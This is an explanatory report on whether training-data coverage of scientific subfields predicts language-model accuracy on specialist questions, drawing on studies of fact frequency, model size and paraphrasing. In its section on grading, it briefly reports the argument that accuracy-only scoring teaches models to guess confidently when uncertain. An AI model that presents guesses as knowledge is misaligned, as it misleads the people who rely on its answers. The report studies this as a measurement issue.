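# Training-data coverage of scientific subfields and language-model accuracy on specialist questions

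## The hypothesis and the terms needed to state it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about some sciences better than others. A common explanation is that their training text contains a great deal about some research areas and very little about others. If this is right, a model's accuracy on expert questions in an area should increase with how well its training text covers that area. People often treat this as settled. In *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers, Barolo (2026) warns readers to expect unreliable answers in niche scientific domains that the training data underrepresent. Whether the hypothesis holds depends on what "covers" means and what counts as an expert question.

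### Where a model's facts come from

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. Developers run a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). They don't mark which facts the model should store, but it cannot reliably continue "the boiling point of benzene is" without storing something about benzene, so it learns facts as a by-product of predicting text.

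According to the report *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers six models whose developers publish their training data, a model gets "most of its knowledge" from pretraining. Four of the six share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. Its scientific text comes from arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers for free; PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers; S2ORC, a collection of academic papers, some in full and some as abstracts only; and general web crawls. A subfield is a research area with its own literature and vocabulary, such as polymer physics, that is smaller than a discipline such as physics. If a subfield's researchers publish mainly in subscription journals, less of their work would get into the corpus.

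Coverage is how much of a subfield's knowledge the training corpus contains, and how often. Exposure is the number of times a single fact occurs in a model's training text. Exposure can differ a lot from the number of documents in the world that state the fact, because developers delete duplicates and sample some sources repeatedly. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) mentions Wikipedia as a source that is often sampled this way. Synthetic text, which other models write, makes exposure harder to count. The *K2-Horizon* training data includes about 10 trillion tokens of it. The developers produced some of this text by retrieving web documents and having a model write new texts from them, so a fact from one page can appear several times in different words. A fact that first appeared after the training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the training data, has an exposure of zero.

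After pretraining, developers post-train the model. They show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then often let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the usual division of labour: "Pretraining gives the model knowledge. SFT gives it form." It also says that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce an attempt it never makes. The hypothesis is therefore about the pretraining corpus.

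The division is not exact, though. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 1.9 trillion tokens of selected text in an intermediate stage, and 330 billion tokens in SFT. The developers built some of the later material from research papers, so counting only the pretraining corpus misses a little of what the model was trained on.

### How evaluators score the answers

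In a closed-book test, the model answers with no search engine and no documents in the prompt. In an open-book test, the prompt includes relevant text. The hypothesis concerns closed-book answers, because supplying the missing text fills the knowledge gap that coverage is supposed to explain. Even a closed-book score doesn't measure stored facts alone. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) states that models in this setting "must rely entirely on their internal knowledge and reasoning capabilities", and the score reflects both.

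Accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right. For multiple-choice questions, evaluators can count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, as Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) do in *The Flaw of Averages*. With four options, blind guessing earns 25% on average, so a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected accuracy of *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. If it knows 20% of the answers in one subfield and 60% in another, its expected accuracies are 40% and 70%, so guessing reduces a 40-point gap in knowledge to a 30-point gap in accuracy.

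Questions with free answers avoid the guessing floor but need a grader. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of 6,000 short factual questions, uses a second model as the grader. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu (a unit of heat) per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a response admitting uncertainty counts as not attempted. Plain accuracy gives credit only for the correct answer, so a model never scores lower by guessing than by leaving a question blank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of grading teaches models to guess when they are uncertain.

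Jackson and colleagues therefore also report an index, calculated as correct answers minus incorrect ones, divided by all questions, times 100. Suppose two models each get 40 of 100 questions right, so their accuracy is identical. If one gets the other 60 wrong, it scores −20. If the other gets 10 wrong and declines 50, it scores 30. Accuracy is still the natural measure for the coverage question, but it depends on how readily a model guesses, which post-training affects. It is therefore safer to compare two subfields within one model than one subfield across two models.

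### Two questions from polymer physics

A specialist question is one that people trained in a subfield can usually answer and other educated people usually cannot. This definition covers some very different questions. Here are two invented examples from polymer physics, the study of long chain-like molecules.

*At what temperature do polystyrene chains dissolved in cyclohexane behave as ideal chains?* They do so at about 34.5 °C, the theta temperature for this polymer and solvent. At that temperature, attraction and repulsion between a chain's segments cancel. At other temperatures, one outweighs the other, so the chain shrinks or swells.

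*Two samples of polystyrene are dissolved in cyclohexane at the theta temperature. The chains in one sample are four times as long as those in the other. How much farther apart are the two ends of a typical chain in the first sample?* They are twice as far apart. At the theta temperature the interactions cancel, so the chain's path is a random walk, and the typical distance between its ends after *N* steps of length *b* is *b*√*N*. Quadrupling *N* doubles this distance.

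The first question is a lookup. Its answer, a theta temperature of 34.5, was measured, and a model that never saw the number in training has no practical way to work it out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) distinguishes facts that rules can settle from arbitrary ones, such as what somebody ate on a given day, which mostly cannot be inferred if they are absent from the training data. A theta temperature isn't arbitrary in quite that sense, since physics determines it. But nobody can derive 34.5 by verbal reasoning alone, so in a closed-book test it is effectively an arbitrary fact.

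The second is a derivation. It needs one piece of polymer physics (what happens at the theta temperature) plus the square-root law for random walks, which also turns up in writing about diffusion, gambling and share prices. A model could have read very little polymer physics and still get it right. It could also get it right without deriving anything, because the exercise and its answer might be in the training data. So the kind of question does not settle whether the model used recall (producing something stored during training) or reasoning (deriving an answer that was not itself stored, by combining facts and procedures). The worst case is contamination, where the test questions themselves are in the training data. Developers try to remove them, but the *K2-Horizon* team's filter looks for overlapping wording, and the team concedes that it will not find a paraphrased or translated question.

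A set of a hundred polymer questions could have ninety that require recalling a fact and ten that require a derivation, or the reverse. Both sets would have the same subfield label, but there is no reason to expect training-data coverage to affect accuracy equally on both.

### The argument

With these terms the hypothesis becomes a short argument.

1. Subfields are unevenly represented in training text.
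2. Whether a model learns a fact depends on how often the fact occurs in that text.
3. Specialist questions turn on such facts.

Therefore a model's accuracy on a subfield's specialist questions follows the subfield's coverage.

Premise 1 is hard to doubt in general, although measuring any one subfield's coverage is a separate problem. Premise 2 comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), which links a model's success on a factual question to the number of related documents in its pretraining data. Premise 3 seems the most open to doubt. It fits the theta-temperature question but fits the chain-length question poorly, and the more answers a model can work out for itself, the fewer questions the premise fits.

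There is also a gap between the premises, because premise 1 is about areas, premise 2 is about single facts, and the facts in a thinly covered area may each be stated often. Suppose a large subfield has 10,000 papers in the corpus, a small one has 1,000, and each paper states 20 facts that an examiner might ask about. If the large subfield has 50,000 such facts, each occurs 4 times on average (200,000 statements of 50,000 facts). If the small one has only 2,000, because its papers keep restating the same basics, each occurs 10 times. The small subfield then has a tenth of the text but 2.5 times the exposure per fact. Real subfields may not follow this pattern, but the argument depends on the assumption that they don't.

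### Rare facts and rare areas

Because of that gap, this report separates two versions of the hypothesis. The fact-level version is that a model tends to fail a question when the fact needed to answer it was rare in training. The subfield-level version is that a model tends to do worse on questions from areas with little training text. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of invented references, offers the subfield-level version as its explanation, proposing that models fabricate less where the training data cover a literature more densely.

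The phrase "long tail", for the many facts that each appear rarely in a corpus, blurs the difference between rare entities and niche expertise. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, include both under it and acknowledge that the literature has no single agreed definition. They also point out that a fact can be rare on the web but foundational in a specialty. The theta temperature is a good example. Formal definitions tend to classify questions. *RPDR* (2026) defines a question as long-tail when the frequency of its subject falls below a chosen threshold. This is convenient, but it measures how often the subject appears, not how often the fact does. For example, many web pages mention polystyrene, mostly in the form of cups and packaging, but hardly any of them mention cyclohexane.

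Different evidence would also count against each version. The fact-level version would be undermined if, on lookup questions from a single subfield, accuracy did not rise with exposure from the rarest facts to the most common, regardless of how accuracy varied between subfields. The subfield-level version would be undermined if a model did as well in a thinly covered area as in a thickly covered one, on questions of the same kind and difficulty, or if an area where it did poorly turned out to have plenty of text. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set aside thin coverage as the reason for models' poor performance in social science after finding that the field's vocabulary was better covered than that of biology or chemistry. Vocabulary is only a rough proxy for knowledge, so this finding weakens the subfield-level version but does not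 refute it.

### Strong and weak claims

The word "follows" is also ambiguous. On the strong reading, for a given model and kind of question, once you know a subfield's coverage, nothing else about the subfield helps you predict the score. This claim is easy to refute. Two subfields with equal coverage and clearly different accuracy would do it, provided the measurements are reliable. So would a model whose scores in a thinly covered subfield rise sharply when it gets more time to reason, because its training corpus has not changed.

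The weak claim is that coverage is one cause among several, so more text about a subfield would raise accuracy there by some amount, other things being equal. This is much harder to refute. A chart of accuracy against coverage could neither refute nor confirm it, because confounders, third factors that affect both, can hide a link or create one. Commercial interest is a plausible confounder. A fashionable subfield attracts more papers, and developers may also pay its experts to write post-training examples. Accuracy would then rise with coverage even if the examples caused all of the improvement. Evidence against the weak claim has to come from experiments that train two otherwise identical models, one with extra text from the subfield, and repeatedly find no difference in accuracy on its questions.

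The weak claim can also be true but useless, because coverage may have too small an effect to matter. For example, ten times as much text might raise accuracy by only one percentage point.

### Who needs to know

A scientist using a model wants to know when to trust an answer that would be slow to check. If something near the strong claim is true, she could decide based on how well the training data covers her subfield. Often she can't look that up because, as Barolo notes, companies usually keep the detailed composition of their proprietary models' training data private. She would have to rely on signs such as how much of her literature is free online. If only the weak claim is true, thin coverage is a reason to double-check a theta temperature but a much weaker reason to distrust a scaling argument.

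Evaluators see an average score and need to know how accuracy varies across subfields. Uzunoğlu and colleagues give the example of a biology test on which a model gets 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology. With equal numbers of questions, the average is 70%, which describes neither subfield. Badhe and colleagues add that standard benchmarks often draw on human exams and trivia from Wikipedia, so the subfields with the least coverage may not be tested at all. If training-data coverage predicts accuracy, evaluators can use it to decide where to look for weak spots before writing any questions. Otherwise, they have to test every subfield separately, including small ones for which few people can write questions.

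## How often a fact appears in training text and whether a model recalls it

Premise 2 is that whether a model learns a fact depends on how often the fact occurs in its training text. Nikhil Kandpal and four colleagues put the founding study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, online in 2022 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. The study used general trivia questions, so it didn't test the premise on specialist science. Newer work on academic text and far larger models supports the premise, but model size and the variety of wording in which a fact appears also matter.

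### Counting documents

Counting a fact's occurrences exactly would require searching hundreds of gigabytes of text for every way of stating it, so Kandpal and colleagues used an approximation. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, because such documents often state the link between them. They found the mentions with an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the corpora used to train two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The team then gave the models questions from two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and compared accuracy with the counts.

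The largest model, BLOOM-176B, has 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant training documents increased from 10 to 10,000, or about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase. The GPT-Neo models showed the same trend on TriviaQA, and both model families showed it on Natural Questions.

The counts are rough. The team took 300 TriviaQA questions and read one counted document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant, which gives the method a precision of about 60%. So a question with 30 counted documents has perhaps 10 that answer it. If that share is the same for rare and common facts, the error only shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale, but if it changes with how famous the entities are, the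 error bends the curve, and one overall precision figure isn't enough to rule that out. The team also discarded every question with a count of zero, reasoning that the linker had probably failed, so the curve doesn't cover facts that are missing from the corpus.

Counting documents that mention both names predicted accuracy better than counting documents that mention a single name. The number of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, also correlated with accuracy, but not among questions whose pair occurred together in fewer than five documents. This fits the earlier example of web pages about polystyrene packaging.

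Questions about rare facts might also be harder for some other reason. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by measuring human accuracy on Natural Questions. Unlike model accuracy, it was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. They guess that questions about obscure things tend to be simple and that the Wikipedia articles about them are short. However, the human raters had the background text in front of them, so their scores show that the rare questions are easy to understand but don't measure how easy the answers are to remember.

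In a further test, the team gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Accuracy improved sharply, most of all on the rare questions, and now fell as the document count rose, as it had for people. So the models could understand the rare questions but had not stored the facts needed to answer them.

### Deleting the documents

To test whether the relevant documents cause the correct answers, the team retrained a model without them. They first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. Then they grouped the TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), took 100 questions from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained the model again on the rest. The retrained model did much worse than the original on questions that had many relevant documents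 before the deletion. On questions that had few, both models did badly and the difference was small.

This experiment is good evidence that the documents matter, but weaker evidence for how recall changes with their number. It compares all of a fact's documents with none of them, so it doesn't show whether a model learns a fact better from 100 documents than from 10. Deleting every document that mentions both Dante and Florence also removes far more than his birthplace. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse in general and probably caused a little of the drop. An experiment that added a known number of statements of each fact would measure the effect of frequency more directly.

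### How the choice of questions sets the score

Even a perfectly measured curve would not be enough to predict a model's test score, because the score also depends on which facts the test covers. Suppose a corpus contains a million facts, ranked from most to least common, and the fact of rank *r* appears 1,000,000/*r* times. The most common fact appears a million times, the thousandth appears 1,000 times and the last appears once. Suppose also that a model recalls every fact that appears at least *t* times and no others. Real models have no such sharp threshold, but assuming one simplifies the arithmetic.

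The model then recalls the first 1,000,000/*t* facts. With *t* = 100, it knows 10,000 facts, or 1% of the total. With *t* = 10, it knows 100,000, or 10%. Its test score could be almost anything:

| How the test-writer picks questions | Score if *t* = 100 | Score if *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every fact is equally likely | 1% | 10% |
| Evenly over the logarithm of rank | 67% | 83% |
| In proportion to how often each fact appears | 68% | 84% |
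| Only facts that appear 100 to 100,000 times | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the test has the same number of questions about each of six bands of ranks: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on, up to a million. With *t* = 100 the model recalls the facts in the first four bands, so it scores 4/6, or 67%. With *t* = 10 it recalls those in the first five and scores 5/6, or 83%. In the third row, the questions are about facts found at random places in the corpus. The facts have about 14.4 million mentions in total, and the 10,000 most common facts account for 9.8 million of them.

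The last row resembles TriviaQA. According to Kandpal and colleagues, its questions are often about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. In the invented corpus, both models would get full marks on such a test, although one can recall ten times as many facts as the other.

A model's score depends at least as much on how the questions were sampled as on the model itself, which is a serious problem for comparing subfields. If an examiner takes polymer questions from an introductory textbook and geochemistry questions from recent papers, the model will look worse at geochemistry even if it would do equally well in both subfields on questions from comparable sources.

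### Facts that appear once

Real models sometimes recall a fact that they have seen only once. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish all of the training text. They took names of people, places and concepts from web pages, Wikipedia and academic papers in the corpus, and counted exact matches of each name in the whole corpus. Another model wrote four-option questions from passages about these people, places and concepts. Ye and colleagues compared very common names with names that appear exactly once, and questions about text in the corpus with questions about events after March 25, 2025, which the models could not have read about.

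| Questions about | 7B model | 13B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common names | 86.5% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| Names that appear once | 53.6% | 60.9% | 68.2% |
| Academic text in the corpus | 75.5% | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| Web text in the corpus | 70.1% | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| Later news (RealTime QA), filtered | 33.9% | 38.2% | 43.6% |
| Later events (Wikipedia), filtered | 32.9% | 36.4% | 43.8% |
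| Later news (RealTime QA), unfiltered | 24.6% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
| Later events (Wikipedia), unfiltered | 47.5% | 52.6% | 60.5% |

Corrected for the 25% expected from guessing, the 7B model's score of 53.6% in the second row means that it recalled about 38% of the answers. That is a large share for facts that appeared once in its training text.

Some of that score probably does not come from memory, because some answers are easy to guess. One sample question in Ye and colleagues' prompts asks for the architectural style of St. John in the Wilderness, a church in Nainital, India, with modern, Gothic, baroque and Renaissance as the choices. A model that had never read about this church could still pick Gothic, because many similar churches are Gothic. The counts also rely on exact spelling, so they may miss a fact that appears under another name or in a paraphrase, a limitation that Ye and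 colleagues acknowledge.

The filtered rows have the opposite problem. To make sure the models didn't know the later events, Ye and colleagues reworded each question without options, asked all three models 11 times each, and discarded every question that any model ever got right. They concede that this selects for questions the models fail. With those questions put back, the 32B model scores 60.5% on later events, and the gap to web text shrinks from about 36 points to about 20. Oddly, the RealTime QA scores go down instead. A gap between seen and unseen text remains in every version, but the seen questions came from encyclopedia entries, web pages and papers, and the unseen ones from news, so exposure isn't the only difference.

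The main claim of Ye and colleagues is that the smaller models store many rare facts that they fail to express. As evidence, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a proposed answer is correct. For names that appear once, the 7B model's probe scored 84, while the model got 54% of the questions right. But these numbers aren't comparable, because the probe score is the average probability that the classifier gives to correct answers. A classifier that called every answer correct would score 100.

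They also report a fairer comparison, in which a second classifier rated all four options and its top-rated option counted as the answer, so guessing again earns 25%. The classifier got 75.7% on names that appear once, 22 points more than the 7B model's own answers. The gap was 11 points at 32B, and for very common names it was about 4 points at 7B and 1 at 32B. Unlike the model, the classifier was trained on labelled answers, but that was true for common names too. A single exposure therefore often seems to leave a trace too weak to produce the right answer, especially in a small model. If so, premise 2 is partly about whether a model can express a fact, not only whether it stores it.

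Asking the model whether it is sure doesn't solve this problem. When Ye and colleagues asked the 32B model to judge its own answers, it was right 84% of the time on academic text from its corpus, but only about 54% of the time on later events, where random guessing would give 50%.

### Bigger models and the 2022 forecast

In LUMOS, accuracy on names that appear once rose by 15 points from the 7B model to the 32B model. Kandpal and colleagues had seen the same effect in BLOOM. They plotted accuracy on questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and a straight line explained 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.98). By extending the line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy.

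The forecast extrapolates far beyond the models tested. The BLOOM models range from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, about two and a half powers of ten, and the forecast extends the trend by almost seven more. The paper's introduction mentions 10^15 parameters, a thousand times fewer than the forecast, and according to the appendix, the answer depends on the model family and the set of questions.

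The best later evidence on model size comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026). Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, all about facts that a model has to store because it cannot work them out. Many ask when an institution was founded, or ask for a named computer scientist's research area and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91).

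GPT-5.5, a closed model from OpenAI, answered 83% of the questions overall. It got 67% on the sixth level, which consists of questions that Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, got wrong. Developers of closed models rarely publish their size, but Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. The forecast of 10^18 parameters is around 200,000 times Li's central estimate, which makes it look far too pessimistic. These results don't strictly refute the forecast, because the two question sets are different and even the best models got only 22% to 28% on the most obscure level. The straight-line trend behind the forecast has held up much better than the forecast itself.

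### How far to trust the size result

The design of Li's test guarantees that larger reference models score higher. Li sorted the questions into seven levels using six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to level 3, for example, if the third model answers it and the second doesn't, and Li dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. So the smallest reference model, with half a billion parameters, answers one of the seven levels, and the fifth, with a trillion, answers five. That is a gain of 57 points over 3.3 powers of ten, or 17 points per tenfold increase in parameters, almost exactly the slope that Li reports.

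We can therefore learn little from the slope. But dozens of other models, from 19 developers, fall close to the same line, which the design does not guarantee. Li also found that scores on SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions, track model size nearly as well (R² of 0.90), though for only ten models.

Within weeks of the paper's first version, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, found that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems cut the size estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. In a reply to their post, Li agreed that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised paper, the source of the figures above, drops the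 penalty for wrong answers, leaves out 89 flawed questions and gives wide ranges for its estimates.

However, the findings about open models held up. In every reasonable subset of the models, Benjamin and Lawrence got a slope of around 15 points per tenfold increase in size. They also confirmed that models of a fixed size are not getting better at recalling obscure facts, which matters more for the coverage question. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 points per month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual recall had improved as quickly as general ability per parameter, the gain would have been about 1.3 points per month. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that demand more reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points per month.

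### Storage limits

Recall probably depends so much on model size because each parameter can store only a limited amount of information. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2025; not the Li cited earlier) trained models on controlled sets of invented facts and found a limit of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Other estimates go up to about 3.6 bits, so the limit is uncertain by a factor of about two.

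A founding year between 1500 and 2025 has roughly 500 possible values and takes about 9 bits to store. A theta temperature between 0 and 200 °C, given to a tenth of a degree, has about 2,000 possible values and takes about 11 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 180 million theta temperatures, far more than polymer science has. The model has room for any one subfield's facts, but the same parameters also have to store what it learns from the rest of the corpus.

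In the invented corpus, this produces a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If a model gets ten times as many parameters and stores ten times as many facts, its threshold falls from 100 occurrences to 10, and it knows 10% of the facts instead of 1%. On a test that spreads its questions evenly over the logarithm of rank, its score rises from 67% to 83%, and another tenfold increase would add the same amount. Li explains the line differently, claiming that the number of facts above a cutoff grows with the logarithm of the cutoff. In the invented corpus, that number is inversely proportional to the cutoff, and the logarithm comes entirely from how the test spreads its questions.

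If storage is the limit, the flat trend over time also makes sense. Developers have been training on more and more text, but a model with no space left can't store more facts just because each one appears more often, so it would keep the most frequent ones. A fact's rank among all the facts in the corpus would then matter more than its number of occurrences. Kandpal and colleagues had already argued that collecting five times as much data would bring only small gains. They also found that the ranking of facts by frequency is similar across five corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

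This would mean that the effect of a subfield's coverage depends on how much other text the corpus contains. Ten times as much polymer text might not help at all if the whole corpus is also ten times as large. This is an inference from several studies. Nobody has shown it directly for a scientific subfield, and Li did not count occurrences in any corpus.

Li looked for what makes a fact easy to recall, and the results suggest that how often the specific fact appears matters more than how famous its subject is. A famous bridge gets thousands of mentions, but few of them include the year it opened. Models named prominent institutions and landmarks correctly 73% of the time but got their founding or opening years right only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%.

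Among the computer scientists, the number of citations explained only about a third of the variation in how many models recognised them. Models recognised researchers in programming languages 44% of the time and researchers in computer architecture 18% of the time, although the architecture researchers had slightly more citations on average. Li suspects that tutorials, course materials and software documentation explain the gap, because they repeat a researcher's name and work in many contexts. Li didn't measure those materials, but controlled experiments have found that restating a fact in varied ways helps models recall it.

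### Why varied wording helps

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) tested whether a model trained to memorise statements such as "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" could recall the same facts when the statements were reworded. For some rewordings, such as "Barack Obama is from", the model recalled the fact in only 20% to 35% of cases.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) give the clearest demonstration in an earlier part of the *Physics of Language Models* series. They wrote six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

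The models memorised the biographies almost perfectly and learned to answer questions about the first half of the people, but they got only 9.7% right on the second half. Neither a larger model nor more repetition helped, even after 1,350 passes over the same biographies. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order. Shuffling the same six sentences into five different orders was enough to reach 70%.

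In the single biographies, the employer always came after the birth date, city, university and subject, so the model learned to predict the employer from that whole string of text rather than from the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by training classifiers on the model's internal activity at different points in the biography. In models trained on one biography per person, a classifier could hardly predict the employer until the word just before it. In models trained on five varied biographies per person, it could do so almost perfectly from the name alone. A question like "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains only the name, so only models trained on varied biographies can answer it. The birth date, which always came directly after the name, was the one item that models could often recall from a single biography (33%).

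This is a problem for any simple version of premise 2. A fact can appear in training more than 1,000 times and still be useless to the model if the wording is identical each time. Real corpora are less extreme, because the web contains plenty of varied descriptions and plenty of questions with answers. In the same experiments, giving varied biographies to only some of the people also improved answers about the others, and mixing questions and answers into the first stage of training raised accuracy on people with a single biography to 86.6%.

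A scientific result, unlike a biography, is not a simple list of facts. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 36 documents that OLMo 2 models had not seen, consisting of computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They compared three ways of using the same number of training tokens: repeating the original document, mixing it with nine paraphrases, or replacing it with "auxiliary views", which explain the same content as a textbook chapter, a blog post and a question-and-answer thread. In the run closest to real pretraining, with a 7B model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stated facts rose from 34.3% to 37.2% with repetition, 37.5% with paraphrases and 42.3% with auxiliary views alone. On questions that required combining facts, auxiliary views raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.9%, while the other two methods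 added less than a percentage point.

Models trained with the auxiliary views learned the facts better than models trained on repeated originals, even though the views contained the exact answer phrases less often. This advantage grew with model size. The gains on factual questions were modest, however, and repeating the original documents worked better when the test asked models to complete a sentence. The experiment lasted only 100 training steps and used models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the effect could differ over a full pretraining run.

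Lee and colleagues also explain why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrasing. Paraphrasing helps when the model trains on small batches, processing little text between weight updates, because it then tends to overfit to repeated wording. In the large batches that developers use in real pretraining, the other text in each batch prevents this overfitting, and paraphrases add almost nothing. Explanations from a different angle still help.

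Training text explains established results in many different ways. For example, textbooks, lecture notes and forum answers all explain why a polymer chain at the theta temperature behaves like a random walk. A theta temperature that a laboratory measured last year may appear only in one table in one paper. If ten websites copy that paper, the number appears in ten more documents, but the model gets no new way to learn it.

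## Measuring how well a training corpus covers a subfield

Premise 1 says that training text represents subfields unevenly. Testing it requires a decision about what to count, because "coverage" can mean at least five quantities:

| Quantity | What it measures | In polymer physics |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Tokens in documents about the subfield | All text about polymers |
| Exposure | How often the model reads the facts that the questions ask about | Statements of the theta temperature of polystyrene in cyclohexane |
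| Variety | How many independent sources and kinds of text state those facts | Papers, textbooks, lecture notes, forum answers |
| Depth | How much of the literature is there as full papers and not only abstracts | Whether the tables of measured values got in |
| Weight | How many times the training run reads each document | Deleted duplicates, repeated sources |

A fact's exposure depends on the weight of the documents that state it, meaning how many times each is used in training. If 20 documents state a fact and each is used three times, the fact has an exposure of 60.

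A corpus can easily contain a lot of text from a subfield without covering it in depth. Suppose it has 12,000 abstracts of 250 words from one subfield, whose journals are behind paywalls, and 500 full papers of 6,000 words from another. Each subfield contributes 3 million words, and the first has 24 times as many papers. But abstracts rarely list measured values such as theta temperatures, so a model would probably learn more of them from the 500 full papers.

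Sampling weights can change a subfield's share of the training text several-fold without any change to the corpus. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained each test model on 29 billion tokens drawn from 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text. In an even draw, each page has about a 15% chance of selection. They then tuned the mix of topics to improve scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and the result strongly favoured science and technology pages. Their method let a topic's share grow by up to 6.5 times, which would raise the chance of selection for a page in that topic to about 94%.

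### How uneven the disciplines are

*Data Darwinism* describes a scientific corpus of about 900 billion tokens and breaks it down by discipline. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) gives separate figures for papers and books, in billions of tokens:

| Discipline | Papers | Books | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 255.1 | 27.8 | 282.8 |
| Human and social subjects | 45.4 | 148.4 | 193.8 |
| Mathematics | 77.3 | 11.2 | 88.5 |
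| Biology | 58.3 | 8.4 | 66.7 |
| Physics | 57.5 | 4.7 | 62.2 |
| Computer science | 49.9 | 10.5 | 60.4 |
| Engineering | 38.0 | 22.2 | 60.2 |
| Chemistry | 42.9 | 7.1 | 50.0 |

Coverage is clearly uneven here, since medicine has almost six times as much text as chemistry. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) also describes scientific training corpora as uneven, and Earth science collections as modest in size.

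The choice of quantity affects how physics and engineering compare. Their totals are nearly equal, but physics has 1.5 times as much text from papers and engineering has 4.7 times as much from books. A model trained on this corpus might do better on recent measurements in physics and on textbook material in engineering, and the totals would not reflect this difference.

These are whole disciplines, though, so polymer physics could be a large or a tiny part of the 62 billion physics tokens. Finding out requires counting the tokens about polymer physics.

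### Counting exact strings

The most direct method is to search the corpus for a phrase and count the matches. Reading trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long, so search tools build a sorted list in advance. Each entry is the text from one position to the end. For "banana", the sorted entries are *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na* and *nana*. The two entries that begin with "ana" are next to each other, so a program can find the first and last of them and calculate that "ana" occurs twice. This is quick even in a very long list.

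Infini-gram, a widely used search engine for training corpora, works this way, but its index takes up several times as much space as the text. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the sorted list to 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes of text from two open training corpora (the Pile and DCLM-baseline) and three web crawls from early 2025. Counting how often a short phrase appears takes less than half a second.

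Counting an exact string misses places where the same fact is worded differently. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web text. They found "Olympics gold medalist" 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times, about 114 times as often.

A specialist fact can be written in many ways. One paper may state that "the theta temperature of polystyrene in cyclohexane is 34.5 °C". Another may call it the theta point or the Flory temperature, write Θ in place of "theta", shorten polystyrene to PS, or give the value as 307.65 K. A table may put the polymer in its title, the solvent in one column and the number in another. A search for the first sentence misses all of these. Searching for documents that mention both polystyrene and cyclohexane, as Kandpal and colleagues did with names, finds more of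 them, but also finds papers that use the pair for another purpose.

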